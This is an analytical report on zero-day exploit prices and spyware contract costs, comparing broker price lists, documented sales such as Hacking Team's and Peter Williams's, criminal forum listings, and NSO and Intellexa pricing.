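| March 2012 | Forbes | iPhone exploit, exclusive | $100,000–$250,000 |
| March 2012 | Forbes | Android exploit, exclusive | $30,000–$60,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone remote jailbreak | up to $500,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | Android full chain | up to $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone remote jailbreak | up to $1.5 million |
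| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone zero-click jailbreak | up to $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android zero-click full chain with persistence | up to $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android zero-click full chain with persistence | up to $2.5 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone one-click chain | up to $1 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android, from one component to a full chain | $200,000–$20 million |
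| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone zero-day | $5 million–$7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android zero-day | up to $5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click full chain by text message | up to $9 million |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any smartphone, by text message | up to $20 million |

### The end of Zerodium's list

Zerodium's prices disappeared from its website in January 2025, ending the best-known series of exploit prices after a little over nine years. The series had already become less informative, since Zerodium's highest price was the same in September 2023 as in September 2019. It also ended too early to show any effect of the AI models that researchers have since used to write exploits.

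Other price lists have disappeared too. The Nvwa Project in China once published detailed prices. An archived copy of its website shows that it paid much less for flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls, than for exploits against phones and computers. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* attributes the disappearance of most open Chinese programmes to changes in regulation.

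### How fast have advertised prices risen?

If a price goes from P₀ to P₁ in n years, its average yearly growth rate is:

g = (P₁ / P₀)^(1/n) − 1

The price of an iPhone exploit rose 28-fold, or about 32% a year, from the $250,000 Forbes listed in 2012 to the $7 million Crowdfense offered in 2024. Crowdfense's own top price for an iPhone exploit rose more slowly, from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, or about 18% a year. Crowdfense first offered $3 million in 2018, and counting from that year lowers the rate to 15%.

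The 32% comes from splicing, which means joining several publishers' lists into one series. Every switch from one publisher to another then looks like a change in price. The 28-fold rise is the product of four steps. The price doubled from the Forbes chart to Zerodium's first list, quadrupled on Zerodium's lists by January 2019, rose by half in the switch to Crowdfense, and then multiplied by 2.33 on Crowdfense's lists:

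2 × 4 × 1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 28

Zerodium's $2 million and Crowdfense's $3 million were both on offer in 2019, so the third step shows a difference between two buyers, not a change over time. The first step is also doubtful because it goes from a journalist's estimate to a broker's maximum. Splicing different sources together can also make prices appear to fall. The top of the Forbes range for Chrome was $200,000 in 2012, and Zerodium offered $80,000 in 2015, though few people would have said Chrome had become easier to hack.

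But the main reason for the gap between 32% and 18% is that Zerodium's top iPhone price grew much faster before 2019 than Crowdfense's did afterwards. The switches explain less of it, because without them the price still rose more than ninefold between November 2015 and 2024, or about 30% a year.

Some of the growth in Zerodium's prices may have come from a change in the product. Its 2015 offer was for a remote jailbreak, while the $2 million in 2019 was specifically for a zero-click one. If the one-click price is the fairer comparison, the iPhone price tripled in the almost four years to the beginning of September 2019, growing about 34% a year. After the cut on 3 September, it was only double the 2015 price, which is growth of 20% a year.

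Prices on the same broker's list also rose at very different rates for different products. From 2019 to 2024, Crowdfense's maximum price rose by about 11% a year for Android, 15% for Chrome and 48% for Safari. These comparisons are rough too, because the short descriptions in press reports may leave out changes in what each exploit had to do.

The most prominent academic estimate, about 44% a year, is higher than most of these. Daniel Woods, Matthias Dellago and Andrew Simpson presented *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* at WEIS (2022), a workshop on the economics of information security. *Confirmed Historical Prices* credits Dellago and colleagues with finding that brokers' maximum published prices rose at this rate, but doesn't specify which products or dates the figure covers. The rate is plausible for the years when Zerodium was updating its list, since its top iPhone price also rose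 by 44% a year, from $500,000 in November 2015 to $2 million in September 2019.

It is much less certain that prices kept rising at that rate. At 44% a year, Zerodium's $2 million in 2019 would have become about $12 million in 2024 and $18 million in 2025. Crowdfense offered only $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024. Advanced Security Solutions offered $20 million in 2025, slightly above the projected price, but the company was less than a month old. Whether growth slowed after 2019 depends on whether that offer was credible.

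## How far are advertised prices from the sums actually paid?

To check a price list, an outsider needs to know what somebody paid for one of the products on it. Very few exploit sales are public in that much detail, and most of those involve buyers who never published a list. These sales don't provide a standard discount for estimating the likely payment from an advertised price.

Court records are the strongest evidence of a payment, because investigators can trace the money and the defendant can dispute the figure. Leaked invoices and contracts are nearly as good, since they weren't written for the public. Official disclosures come next, though they tend to give totals without the number of exploits. Journalism follows, and is stronger when reporters name their sources. An advertised offer is weaker than all of these because it doesn't show that a sale took place. Forum listings are the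 weakest, since anyone can post one under a false name for an exploit that may not exist.

The online compilation *Confirmed Historical Prices* uses a similar ranking. It is useful for finding the original documents but not reliable enough to replace them. For example, its top category, confirmed sales, includes a $95,000 Windows exploit that Hacking Team negotiated for but apparently never bought.

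### One exploit, three prices

In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Charlie Miller (2007) gives an unusually detailed account of selling an exploit himself. Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) for five years, found a remotely exploitable flaw in a common Linux program in the summer of 2005. He and the NSA then spent months disputing whether his discovery was classified. After he won, a friend's company offered the exploit to several government agencies in return for 10% of the price.

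One agency offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he should have asked for more. But the $80,000 depended on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux, which it didn't yet do. Miller handed over the code so that the agency could try to adapt it. Two weeks later the agency still hadn't decided, and Miller was getting nervous because it had his exploit and hadn't paid him. He posted a cryptographic hash of the exploit, a kind of fingerprint, to a public mailing list so that he could later prove he had the code by that date. A few days later he agreed to take $50,000 whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and the cheque arrived in September 2006.

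The price fell 37.5%, from $80,000 to $50,000, but the second deal also moved the risk that the exploit wouldn't work on the required version from Miller to the buyer. If the exploit had less than a 62.5% chance of working, the first deal was worth less than $50,000 to him on average, so he may have lost nothing by accepting the second. It is harder to explain why one agency agreed to pay eight times what the other had offered for the same code. Miller thought his own price might have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

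Miller's next attempt to sell an exploit earned nothing. In January 2007, an acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, and Miller helped him turn it into a sellable exploit. Miller guessed that it was worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. Offers started at $5,000, and he eventually agreed to sell it to a security company for $12,000, but then learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw. Lists of sale prices leave out failed deals like this one, so they overstate what a researcher can expect to earn from an exploit.

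### What Hacking Team paid

Hacking Team's leaked e-mails are more informative than a single sale because they include the negotiations. Tsyrklevich found that the company bought three exploits for the Flash media player from Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000 in October 2013, $40,000 in January 2014 and $39,000 in April 2015. It paid in instalments, which for the first exploit were $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000. Counting Toropov's free replacement for the third, the company paid $124,000 for four exploits, an average of $31,000.

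The price was a poor guide to how long an exploit would keep working. Adobe, the maker of Flash, took about a year and a half to patch the flaw behind the $45,000 exploit, but less than a month to patch the one behind the $39,000 exploit. The $40,000 exploit still worked when the archive leaked in July 2015.

Toropov's prices of $39,000 to $45,000 were for non-exclusive sales, while the Forbes chart of 2012 listed exclusive prices of $40,000 to $100,000 for Flash or Java exploits, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. Toropov usually charged three times as much for exclusivity, which would put his prices at roughly $117,000 to $135,000, above the top of the Forbes range. Without this adjustment, his prices look lower than those in the chart, though they may have been higher.

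The broker Netragard first asked $100,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit, and Hacking Team bought it for $80,500, or 19.5% less. The two prices may be for different products, because the $80,500 version probably lacked an escape from the program's sandbox, and Netragard sold that escape separately for about $90,000 to $120,000. Netragard's June 2014 catalogue also offered the Reader exploit non-exclusively for $90,000. If Hacking Team bought on those terms, the discount was only about 11%.

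In the Windows deal that apparently never closed, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International lowered its price from $150,000 to $95,000 for an exclusive exploit that could escape application sandboxes. Hacking Team would have paid half up front and the rest over four months. But the e-mails stopped before testing began, and the broker later listed the exploit as still available. Another supplier, COSEINC of Singapore, asked about $360,000 for an exploit that would escape Internet Explorer's sandbox, and Hacking Team seems to have turned it down. Tsyrklevich warned that sellers have an incentive to state high prices, and that many of the exploits brokers offer never sell.

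Hacking Team also tried hiring a researcher directly. It suspected that firms such as Vupen bought most of their exploits and passed on the cost. In 2014 it signed a one-year consulting contract with Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, for about $60,000. By April 2015, after about eight months, he had an exploit that took control of Windows from inside the Chrome and Internet Explorer sandboxes, and the company paid him a bonus of about $20,000. Eight months of his fee plus the bonus is roughly $60,000, compared with the $95,000 the broker asked for a similar product. Figures for the cost of making an exploit, rather than buying one, are rare, but this one leaves out some of the work because Ching had already demonstrated an early version before he signed the contract.

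Hacking Team was not a typical customer. Vupen told it that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and weren't worth selling to its customers for $50,000. Vupen also limited its iPhone exploits to certain buyers, presumably government agencies with more money. Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, said that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost over a million dollars, though he thought such exploits were overpriced. Zerodium's first list, published a few months after the Hacking Team leak, offered $500,000 for a remote iPhone jailbreak. Both figures could have been accurate, because Desautels was describing what a customer would pay and Zerodium what it would pay a researcher.

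### The FBI's iPhone and the NSA's budget

In 2016, the FBI paid the Australian firm Azimuth Security $900,000 to unlock an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino shooters. *Confirmed Historical Prices* attributes the figure to a 2021 Washington Post report. The payment was nearly twice the $500,000 on Zerodium's list at the time, so it might seem to show that real prices were higher than advertised ones.

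But Azimuth's product wasn't on the list. The FBI had the phone and needed to get past the passcode. A remote exploit that required the owner to open a web page would have been useless, because the owner was dead. The FBI was also under unusual pressure, having gone to court to make Apple help. Agencies also value the same exploit differently. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) explains that the FBI often needs access for a single investigation, while the NSA wants exploits it can keep using without anyone noticing.

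The public record shows how much the NSA budgeted for exploits but not what it paid for each one. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 list $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities that year, a figure that *Confirmed Historical Prices* also credits to the Washington Post. The compilation divides this budget by estimated prices of $40,000 to $250,000 and concludes that the agency bought 100 to 600 exploits. That range may be about right, but it can't be used to test the price estimates because it was calculated from them. If the agency bought only ten exploits, it could have paid an average of about $2.5 million each.

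### The tools stolen from Trenchant

The case of Peter Williams comes closest to a test of a published price list. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant, which L3Harris had formed from Azimuth and Linchpin Labs. He sold them to Operation Zero. According to the Justice Department, his contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million. Divided by eight, that is about $162,000 per component, less than a hundredth of the $20 million in Operation Zero's best-known offer.

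Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes Williams's contracts with the broker, based on a court document that accompanied his guilty plea. Williams contacted the broker in April 2022 and signed a first contract for about $240,000. On 4 December 2023, he signed another for $2 million. In June 2025, he agreed to sell a third tool for $500,000, in one payment of $300,000 and two of $100,000, and delivered it days before he met the FBI to discuss the thefts. The broker typically made a first payment after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. Williams also agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

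For at least one tool, Operation Zero seems to have promised Williams about as much as it advertised. The court document described the $2 million in his December 2023 contract as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the broker had advertised that September. The $20 million was the most the broker would pay for a complete phone exploit, and Williams sold components, for which the same announcement offered as little as $200,000. The $20 million figure therefore doesn't show that Operation Zero pays less than 1% of its advertised prices.

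Williams's contracts were worth about $500,000 per tool on average, roughly three times what he received. The shortfall on the $500,000 contract is easy to explain, because the last instalment was due in September 2025 and he confessed to the FBI in August. The shortfall on the $2 million contract is harder to explain, since 20 months passed between that contract and his confession. If he received only $1.3 million in total, and $300,000 of it came from the June 2025 contract, then the other seven tools brought in about $1 million between them, and the broker paid at most about half of the $2 million. Perhaps a maker patched the flaw, or the broker didn't pay what it owed. He may also have received more, since the court document put his upfront payments at over $1.3 million.

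The tools were also stolen, so Williams didn't have to recover the cost of developing them. A researcher who had spent a year on an exploit might refuse $240,000 for it, but almost any payment was profit for Williams, who already earned a large salary. He couldn't honestly offer exclusivity either, because Trenchant made the tools for the US government and its allies. Both facts would tend to lower the price, although the broker may not have known either.

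Estimates of what the tools were worth to Trenchant are much higher. When it announced the sentence, the Justice Department put the company's loss at $35 million. Zero Day later reported that this was Williams's own estimate for two of the eight tools. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but the court added $10 million to the $1.3 million he already owed. These figures reflect lost business, including possible sales to several allied governments, rather than production costs. They suggest that the maker of an exploit can earn far more from it than a broker would pay a single seller.

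Operation Zero could also earn more than it paid by reselling the tools. Williams recognised some of his code being used by a South Korean broker but kept selling. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes a US Treasury statement that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Nobody has published the resale price, so Operation Zero's margin is unknown.

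The court papers didn't name the buyer. The US government confirmed that it was Operation Zero only on 24 February 2026, the day of the sentence and the sanctions, The Record reported. Without that confirmation, outsiders could not have been sure which price list to compare with the contracts. The State Department acted under a new law against benefiting from stolen trade secrets, which it was using for the first time. The sanctions may affect what the company pays in future, since anyone who sells to it now takes a greater legal risk.

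### Prices on criminal forums

Most criminals who infect computers in bulk buy much cheaper goods. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Luca Allodi analysed 89 exploits traded on a closed Russian-language forum between 2010 and 2017. Their estimated prices averaged $969, and the most expensive cost $8,000.

These exploits were n-days, and criminals could sometimes get similar code for free. *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits* points out that researchers often post proof-of-concept exploits that anyone can download. Sellers also bundled many of the exploits, for example in exploit kits, which are web servers that try several exploits on each visitor. Customers usually rented a kit for between a week and a month, so the rent was only one customer's share of the cost of the exploits.

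Allodi had better evidence of real trade than most studies of criminal forums have. The administrators punished fraudulent sellers, and most sellers used an escrow service, which holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. He also compared the exploits with data from the security company Symantec, which had detected large-scale attacks on 84% of the flaws. But in an initial sample of 50 posts, he found only one advertisement for a zero-day, which drew 44 replies with no sign of a sale. He found evidence of trade for five of the nine advertisements that identified their flaws by official catalogue number.

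More recent studies cover listings. Kaspersky counted 547 in 2023 and 2024. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a study by BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, of advertisements for zero-days from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15%, mostly through flaws in plug-ins. Linux and the security company Fortinet accounted for 7% each. Phones, which dominate the brokers' lists, had no category of their own.

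Some of the deals in BI.ZONE's study closed in under six hours, far less than the two weeks of testing that brokers' customers expect. Only a quarter of the sellers claimed that their exploit worked on current versions of the software, and BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation of what the exploits could do.

Asking prices can still be high. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes an $80,000 exploit for Joomla, another program for running websites. That is ten times the highest price in Allodi's data. It doesn't show that criminals now pay ten times as much, because the exploit was supposedly a zero-day and there is no evidence that anyone bought it.

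### Can a list price be corrected?

*Confirmed Historical Prices* offers a rule of thumb that brokers pay 30 to 70% of their advertised maximums, but it gives no source for the rule. Its main example, the $162,000 average from the Williams case, doesn't fit the rule because it is 0.8% of the advertised maximum of $20 million.

The documented negotiations don't support a single percentage either:

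| Deal | Earlier price | Outcome | Why the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's Linux exploit, 2006 | $80,000, with a condition | $50,000 paid | The buyer dropped the condition |
| Miller's PowerPoint exploit, 2007 | $12,000 agreed | Nothing paid | Microsoft had patched the flaw |
| Windows exploit from Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, 2013 | $150,000 asked | $95,000 negotiated, apparently never paid | Bargaining, then the talks lapsed |
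| Netragard's Adobe Reader exploit, 2014 | $100,000 asked | $80,500 paid | Bargaining, and perhaps no sandbox escape |
| Williams's eight components, 2022–2025 | About $4 million promised | $1.3 million received | His confession, and possibly failed or patched tools |

The earlier prices were all private quotes or contracts, each for a particular exploit. A public list price is normally the maximum for the best exploit of its type, so a researcher with an unreliable exploit might be paid much less even if the broker exaggerated nothing.

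One correction is possible when the payment terms are known. Brokers typically pay half up front, a quarter after 30 days and a quarter after another 30 days, as long as nobody discovers the flaw, according to The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018). If *P* is the agreed price and *s* is the chance that the flaw survives each month, the average payment is:

P × (0.5 + 0.25s + 0.25s²)

If important phone exploits last three to six months on average, as Crowdfense estimates, and the risk is the same every month, then *s* is between about 0.72 and 0.85. An exploit priced at $1 million would then bring in about $810,000 to $890,000 on average. Exclusivity is harder to correct for, because the discount for giving it up varied so much between Hacking Team's suppliers.

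These adjustments matter less than finding out what the buyer received. Comparing the price of a component with that of a full chain can produce an error of a factor of ten or more, as with the $2 million contract and the $20 million offer. When a list is out of date, even the direction of the error is uncertain, because brokers may now pay more than their old prices. Without details of the product and the terms, it is most defensible to leave the list price unadjusted and treat it as the most that the broker said it would pay.

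Actual sales are more useful for Schechter's purpose, since they put an upper limit on the cost to break. Toropov's first sale shows that in October 2013, a customer he was willing to deal with could break Flash for $45,000 or less. Williams's sales also set a limit, at least for Operation Zero, which could get Trenchant's tools for whatever it paid him. But they don't show what the tools cost to make, because a thief can sell an exploit for less than its production cost and still profit.

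## What do spyware contracts reveal about the cost of hacking?

A government without its own hackers can do little with a single exploit like the ones Toropov and Williams sold. It would still need someone to deliver the exploit to a phone, collect the data without revealing who was spying, and find another exploit when the phone's maker patched the flaw. Spyware vendors do all of this for their customers. Leaked proposals and WhatsApp's 2019 lawsuit against NSO Group have exposed many of their prices, but those prices are for the whole service.

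### What the customer gets

Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) describes NSO's service from company documents made public through the lawsuit. The customer gets a dashboard and storage servers, usually on its own premises. To attack someone, an operator enters a phone number. The system identifies the phone's type, network and apps, which determine which exploit to use. If the attack succeeds, it installs an implant, the program that does the spying. NSO runs the servers that deliver the implant and carry the data back, and it creates new accounts and domain names for each customer to make attacks hard to trace. Its support centre monitors customers' systems around the clock.

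NSO also replaces exploits that stop working. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that customers could not choose between zero-click methods and didn't care which one they used, "as long as they get the intelligence they need". His deposition is in the *Designation List Report* (2025), one of several transcripts that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, published after the trial.

A licence limits how many different people the customer may target, how many phones it may infect at once, and in which countries. The system checks these limits before each attack.

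### NSO's rate card

In September 2016, Nicole Perlroth of The New York Times described an NSO commercial proposal, in a report that the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted. NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on 10 iPhones or 10 Android phones, so the first 10 phones cost $1.15 million, or $115,000 each. The customer could add 10 more phones for $150,000, 20 for $250,000, 50 for $500,000 or 100 for $800,000. Each extra phone in the largest package cost $8,000, and a customer who bought that package would have paid $1.95 million for 110 phones, or about $17,700 each. Maintenance cost another 17% of the total price every year after the first.

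These prices suggest that NSO had high fixed costs, which stay the same however many phones a customer attacks, and a low marginal cost, which is the cost of attacking one more phone. If NSO had charged $8,000 for every phone, the first ten would have accounted for only $80,000 of the $1.15 million, and the other $1.07 million would have been the price of the system itself.

NSO would probably not have sold hacks of extra phones at a loss, so each extra phone probably cost it less than $8,000 to hack. The $1.07 million is weaker evidence about its fixed costs, because NSO could have been charging what a government would pay.

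NSO used the same exploits for many customers, so neither $115,000 nor $8,000 is the cost of an exploit. If NSO spent $3 million on an exploit chain and spread the cost over 30 customers, each customer's share would be $100,000, whether that customer spied on ten phones or 110. With three customers, each share would be $1 million. The rate card doesn't show how many customers NSO had or how many exploits it needed to keep them supplied.

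The rate card is also a poor guide to which phones were hardest to hack. NSO charged the same for iPhones and Android phones, while Zerodium's November 2015 list offered researchers five times as much for an iPhone chain as for an Android one. NSO charged $500,000 to hack five BlackBerry phones, or $100,000 each before the installation fee, compared with $65,000 for each iPhone. Perhaps fewer customers bought BlackBerry attacks, so each had to pay more of the development cost. *Confirmed Historical Prices* wrongly lists the BlackBerry price as covering ten phones, which hides this difference.

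### What exploits cost one vendor

Hacking Team is unusual because records of both its purchases and its sales leaked. The exploit purchases described earlier, including Eugene Ching's contract and bonus, came to about $285,000. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists a 2012 sale to Sudan's intelligence service for €960,000, then about $1.25 million. That one contract was worth more than four times as much as those purchases, though the $285,000 leaves out the salaries of the company's own staff and any other purchases.

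The compilation also lists an Egyptian customer that paid €58,000, about $73,000, for Hacking Team's "Exploit Portal" in early 2012. This is closer to a price for exploits alone, but it bought one customer access to a supply shared with others. The Egyptian defence ministry's contract for the spyware was worth €598,000, about ten times as much.

### Prices and research costs in the WhatsApp case

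WhatsApp won its lawsuit in a federal court in California, and NSO has appealed, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Despite the appeal, the testimony about prices is still nearly as useful, because NSO's own executives gave it under oath.

Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice president of global business operations, described its prices from 2018 to 2020 in another of Meta's transcripts, also titled *Designation List Report* (2025). She remembered a standard price in Europe of about $7 million for 15 targets at a time, using only attacks that required a tap. Zero-click attacks could add $1 million to $1.5 million, and permission to attack phones outside the customer's country could add $1 million to $2 million. She thought some customers might have paid more than the standard price. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for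 spyware abuses* reports a similar figure from a court filing, up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence.

The standard price is about $467,000 for each of the 15 places, but one place can be used to spy on several people in turn. If the licence lasted a year and the customer moved each place to a new target every month, the 15 places would cover 180 people, at about $39,000 each.

The add-ons for zero-click attacks and for attacking phones abroad cost roughly the same, although only the first required better exploits. Permission to attack phones abroad may have brought NSO some legal and political risk, but it was mainly a change to the licence. The zero-click add-on cost only 14 to 21% of the standard price, whereas in September 2019 Zerodium offered twice as much for a zero-click iPhone chain as for a one-click chain. Both prices make sense if NSO could sell the same zero-click method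 to many customers. Gil described the zero-click add-on as an "upsell" for older customers, whose contracts dated from before NSO had such methods.

NSO's research budget is better evidence of what exploits cost to make. The company admitted at trial that it spent tens of millions of dollars a year developing ways to install its spyware through messaging apps, browsers and operating systems, according to Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025). An outsider would need to know how many methods this spending produced to calculate the cost of each one.

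The number of methods is known only for WhatsApp, where NSO used three in about two years. The Record's *1,400 Pegasus spyware infections detailed in WhatsApp’s lawsuit filings* gives the dates. NSO began testing a method called Heaven on WhatsApp's servers around April 2018 and supplied it to customers soon afterwards. WhatsApp's updates in September and December blocked it. In February 2019, NSO replaced it with Eden, which WhatsApp blocked in May. A third method, Erised, kept working until some time after May 2020, even though WhatsApp had sued in October 2019. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) cited NSO's repeated redesigns as a reason to ban it from targeting WhatsApp again.

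Heaven lasted about eight months and Eden about three, so a customer who bought either one as a single exploit would soon have needed another. But replacing a method may be much cheaper than inventing one. Eden differed from Heaven mainly in sending its traffic through WhatsApp's relay servers instead of NSO's.

In a document in Calcalist's *Inside NSO’s WhatsApp hack*, Meta estimated that these attacks brought NSO $61.71 million in revenue between the second quarter of 2018 and the second quarter of 2020. NSO used all three methods during that period, although Calcalist attributes the money to a single vulnerability. Meta put the profit at $21.31 million to $40.24 million, depending on how it counted research costs. Subtracting the profit from the revenue leaves costs of about $21.5 million to $40.4 million, or $7 million to $13.5 million per method.

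This may be the closest public evidence comes to a production cost for this kind of method, but the estimate is very rough. Meta made it for a lawsuit in which it was seeking damages, and the costs may include more than research. Eden probably cost less than Heaven because NSO could reuse much of its work on Heaven. The total also changes by almost $19 million depending on how much of NSO's general research Meta assigned to WhatsApp.

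The same revenue doesn't give a reliable cost per target. Calcalist reports an internal list of 1,223 people targeted through WhatsApp, which would imply about $50,000 per person. But the list may cover a much shorter period than the revenue does. NSO's head of research testified that the company broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million for using WhatsApp*. If it broke into 5,000, all through WhatsApp, the average would be about $12,000 per device.

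### Intellexa's proposals

Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the spyware Predator, priced its product similarly. A leaked proposal, Intellexa's *Predator Premium National System* (2021), offered one-click attacks on iPhones and Android phones for €13.6 million. The customer could infect 20 phones at a time and 400 in total, an average of €34,000 per infection. Another 100 infections would cost €900,000, or €9,000 each. At that rate, the original 400 would account for €3.6 million, leaving €10 million for the rest of the system.

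SecurityWeek reported on another leaked Intellexa proposal, which allowed 10 infections at a time and 100 in total for about €8 million. That is an average of €80,000 per infection, more than twice the average for the larger package. The larger package spread the cost of the system over four times as many infections, so the difference is not evidence that phones were harder to hack in one case than in the other.

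| Offer | Price | Limit | Average price | Price of an extra phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO rate card, reported in 2016 | $1.15 million | 10 phones | $115,000 per phone | $8,000–$15,000 |
| NSO standard price in Europe, 2018–2020 | about $7 million | 15 at a time | $467,000 per place | Unknown |
| Intellexa proposal, February 2021 | €13.6 million | 20 at a time, 400 in total | €34,000 per infection | €9,000 |
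| Another Intellexa proposal | about €8 million | 10 at a time, 100 in total | €80,000 per infection | Unknown |

Intellexa's prices for optional extras are more evidence that prices didn't simply follow technical difficulty. The company charged €2.4 million to keep the implant on a phone after a restart, but €3.5 million for permission to attack foreign phone numbers, which may not have required any new exploits.

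The main price included training and a year of updates and support. From the second year, maintenance cost 25% of the contract, or €3.4 million a year. Some of that money had to pay for new exploits. According to CyberInsider, Google has attributed at least 15 zero-days to Intellexa since 2021. There may be others that nobody has caught. But Intellexa's proposal didn't guarantee uninterrupted access. The company promised to support a particular device or software version only once it had the capability to do so, so the customer carried some of the risk that a phone update would stop the attacks. The customer also had to provide its own domains and anonymous servers, which NSO supplied as part of its service.

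### Government spending and resellers' mark-ups

Government spending totals are harder to interpret than proposals because they rarely show how many phones the money covered. Perlroth also obtained NSO e-mails from 2013 showing that Mexico had paid more than $15 million for three projects over three years. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, the Mexican government later disclosed that it had spent $61 million on 31 contracts between 2011 and 2018. The average is almost $2 million per contract, but the compilation also lists a $32 million contract with the attorney general's office in 2014. If that was one of the 31, the other 30 averaged less than $1 million.

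A payment for spyware may not be for the payer's own spying. Court records show that the CIA and FBI together paid NSO $7.6 million. According to The Times of Israel, earlier reporting had found that the CIA financed a purchase by Djibouti and that the FBI bought the spyware for testing.

Resellers also add to the price. In Ghana, NSO reportedly sold Pegasus to a reseller for $5.5 million, and the reseller charged the state's communications authority $8 million, a mark-up of about 45%. Ghana later jailed three former officials over the deal, so the mark-up may not be a normal commercial margin. In Poland, the company MATIC added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to the anti-corruption bureau, according to Roberts and colleagues.

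People in the industry told Roberts and colleagues that each broker adds 10 to 15% to the price of an exploit. Ghana's mark-up was much larger, possibly because resellers often do more than brokers, such as training the customer and adapting the product to local conditions. Treating Ghana's $8 million as NSO's price would overstate NSO's price by 45%.

### The price of access

Spyware contracts are most useful for measuring what a state without its own hackers must pay to get into phones. In Europe between 2018 and 2020, the price was about $7 million for 15 phones at a time, if Gil remembered correctly. That included servers, support and the vendor's profit, which should be counted because such a state would need the whole service. A reseller's mark-up should be counted too if the state can't buy directly.

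In Schechter's terms, a completed contract puts an upper limit on the cost to break the phones it covers, at least for buyers whom the vendor and its export authorities will accept. A government must pay millions to start hacking phones, but once it has Pegasus or Predator, the limit for each additional phone may fall to about $8,000 or €9,000.

Competition can change the price of access even if phones are no easier to hack. Shohat testified that he knew of no competitor in 2018 or 2019 that could attack a broad range of Android phones without the user tapping anything, but that by 2024 he believed some could. NSO may therefore have been able to charge far more than its costs then, and new rivals could have forced it to lower its prices even if exploits were no cheaper to produce.

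## Do exploit prices follow difficulty or demand?

Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024. iPhones may have become harder to hack, but governments may also have become more eager to hack them or had more money to spend on it. Either change would raise the price, so the price alone doesn't show which one did. Economists call this an identification problem.

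### Two ways to double a price

Suppose buyers want Q = a − bP exploit chains a year when each costs P million dollars, and sellers supply Q = cP. A larger *a* means that buyers want more chains at any given price, and a larger *c* means that chains are easier to make. Supply matches demand when:

P = a / (b + c)

With *a* = 12, *b* = 2 and *c* = 4, sellers supply eight chains a year at $2 million each. If the phone's maker improves its defences and *c* falls to 1, sellers can supply only a quarter as many chains at any price. The price rises to $4 million and sales fall to four. If the defences stay the same but buyers' budgets grow and *a* rises to 24, the price also rises to $4 million, but sales double to 16.

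An outsider who knew the number of sales could tell these two cases apart. Some other facts would help too:

| Fact | If the phone became harder to hack | If buyers wanted exploits more |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exploits sold | Falls | Rises |
| Time until someone fills an offer | Lengthens | Shortens as the offer rises |
| Prices for other targets | Change little | Rise too, if budgets grew generally |
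| Hours of work per exploit | Rise | Stay the same |

Brokers rarely publish information about supply or demand. The best exception came in September 2019, when Zerodium cut its price for one-click iPhone exploits. Both Zerodium and Crowdfense said at the time that more iPhone exploit chains were for sale. A price that falls while more chains are on offer points to easier supply rather than weaker demand.

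Crowdfense's maximum price for Android exploits rose by about 11% a year between 2019 and 2024, while its maximum for Safari exploits rose by 48% a year, so general growth in budgets can't fully explain the increases. Its customers might have become especially interested in Safari, though, so the difference doesn't prove that Safari's defences improved the most.

Working time is the most direct measure of difficulty. It's a better measure than production cost because competition for a few skilled people can raise their pay even if the work is no harder.

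### The case for hardening

People in the trade mostly attribute the price rise to hardening, the changes makers introduce so that their products are harder to exploit. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) consulted about 30 people, including founders of exploit firms and current and former officials. Her industry sources said that developing an exploit took days or weeks in the early 2000s and now takes six to 18 months or more, and that this had driven up prices.

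She gives several reasons why the work takes longer. Taking over a modern phone usually requires an exploit chain, and phone makers patch quickly, so researchers often have to repair the chain. Products have also become so complex that many researchers specialise in one of them. CXOToday's *Zero-day Exploits Get Costlier* gives a similar explanation for Crowdfense's 2024 prices: a decade earlier, a single researcher could find several zero-days and turn them into a working exploit, but by 2024 this took a team.

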